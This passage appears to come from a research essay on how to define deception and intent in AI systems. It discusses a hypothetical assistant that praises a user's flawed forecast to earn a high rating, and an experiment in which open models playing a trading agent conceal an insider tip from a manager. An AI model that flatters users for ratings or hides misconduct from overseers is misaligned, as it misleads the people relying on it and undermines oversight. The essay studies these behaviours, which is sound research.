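*AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, says the central debate over how to define deception is about the role of intent. An earlier survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2023), by Peter Park, Simon Goldstein and others, uses a definition that does not strictly require a goal of producing false beliefs. The definition covers assistants that systematically tell users what they want to hear, so it would cover Lena's assistant regardless of how the answer gets its rating.

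Similar reasoning applies to manipulation. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that accounts of manipulation based on intention are hard to apply to AI systems, since people generally think such systems lack intentions. It adds that unintended manipulation by AI may be a much greater threat than people deliberately using AI to manipulate others.

However, if we leave intent out, chance behavior can look like deception. Shkolnikov imagines a program that flips one coin to choose whether to trade on inside information and another to choose whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and doesn't admit it, which looks deceptive even though the prospect of misleading someone influenced neither choice.

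Including intent in a definition is no easier, because researchers then need evidence of it. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) requires both a deceptive intention and deceptive behaviour for something to count as deception. Its test uses puzzles about whether one person can contact another through a chain of links, and treats a difference in error rates between complete and broken chains as a sign of intention. Shkolnikov objects that ordinary limits on ability could cause this difference, and that the test doesn't show how the model would gain from misleading anyone.

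Shkolnikov's own experiment varied what the listener knew. Two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, played a trading system that had acted on a secret tip and had to report to a manager, Amy. Gemma's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher when Amy didn't already know about it, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. So the opportunity to mislead her made a difference, but the size of the difference depended heavily on the wording. With negatively framed questions, it was only 8 points for Gemma and 1 point for Qwen.

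The results fit less well with the idea that the models concealed the tip for profit. In an exploratory comparison, telling the trading system to maximise returns increased concealment even when concealment would forfeit the gains. If the system concealed the tip to make a profit, the instruction should have reduced concealment in that case.

A developer could run a similar test on Lena's assistant by telling it that her accountant has already shown her the error. If the assistant still called the forecast sound, it was probably not trying to make her believe that.

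### Mental words for machines

Some researchers would rather not describe AI systems in terms of intent. In 2022, Murray Shanahan warned that words such as "believes", "knows" and "intends" encourage people to think of AI systems as human. Others have defined lying by language models without mentioning intent, because they think intention has no clear definition for such models.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* replies that a definition based on behaviour avoids these problems. "The assistant intends a high rating" becomes a prediction about what the assistant would do if the rating were guaranteed, and an experiment can show that the prediction is false. This is a good reply to the charge that the word is meaningless when applied to machines, but a weaker one to Shanahan's worry about how people will understand the word, because someone who reads in a newspaper that an assistant "intended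 to deceive" won't think of that prediction.

A behavioural test also depends on knowing how the system represents its situation. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) accepts that attributing beliefs to language models often helps people predict them, but warns that a model's beliefs change easily with context and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) recommends caution with the word "deception" unless experiments show that a model misled someone while representing the facts accurately.

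### Reporting aims and known effects separately

Researchers could avoid much of the dispute by reporting what a system aimed at and what it knowingly caused as separate findings, without deciding which of them to call intentional. Criminal law makes a similar distinction. The American Model Penal Code separates acting purposely from acting knowingly, which means being aware that a result is practically certain. Under the English doctrine of oblique intent, judges in murder cases since R v Woollin have told jurors not to infer intention from a side effect unless death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant realised it.

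The law of deceit shows how much can depend on this. A person commits deceit if they state as fact something they know to be false, intending someone else to act on it, and that person does so and suffers a loss. According to a legal analysis cited in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, oblique intent is enough. So a human adviser who told Lena that her forecast was sound just to get a good review, knowing that she would almost certainly borrow money as a result, could be liable even though the loan was a side effect.

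For the assistant, suppose that praise alone earns the rating. The assistant expects a high rating with probability 0.98 and expects Lena to believe the praise with probability 0.97. If she believes it, she will borrow money with probability 0.6, so the overall probability of the loan is 0.97 × 0.6 = 0.58. If "knowingly" means with a probability of at least 0.95, the report would look like this:

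| Outcome | Aimed at? | Probability | Knowingly caused? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High rating | Yes | 0.98 | Yes |
| False belief | No | 0.97 | Yes |
| Loan | No | 0.58 | No, but a foreseen risk |

People who think deception requires an aim and people who think knowledge is enough could both use this report. The loan raises the question of recklessness, which under the Model Penal Code depends on whether the risk was justified as well as how large it was.

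*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* points out that oblique intent has a practical advantage, because a court can often establish it without identifying the system's exact aim. But someone still has to find out what the system expected. Asking a panel whether the assistant "knew" might bring the asymmetry back, because people more readily say that the chairman knew about a harmful effect than about a helpful one. A probability threshold avoids this if researchers can measure the probability.

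Knowingly causing harm isn't always blameworthy, either. A father might throw his child out of a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause serious injury, because the fire would otherwise kill the child. The legal scholar J. C. Smith argued that the law should not treat a result as obliquely intended if the person was acting to prevent that very result.

The list of known effects could also be endless. Ashton's formal version of oblique intent doesn't depend on the agent's preferences, so a plane owner who plants a bomb instead of going shopping obliquely intends not to go shopping. Somebody has to choose which effects to report, and will usually choose the harmful ones. This choice depends on values, as the side-effect asymmetry may, but people can see the choice and argue about it separately from what the system aimed at or knew.
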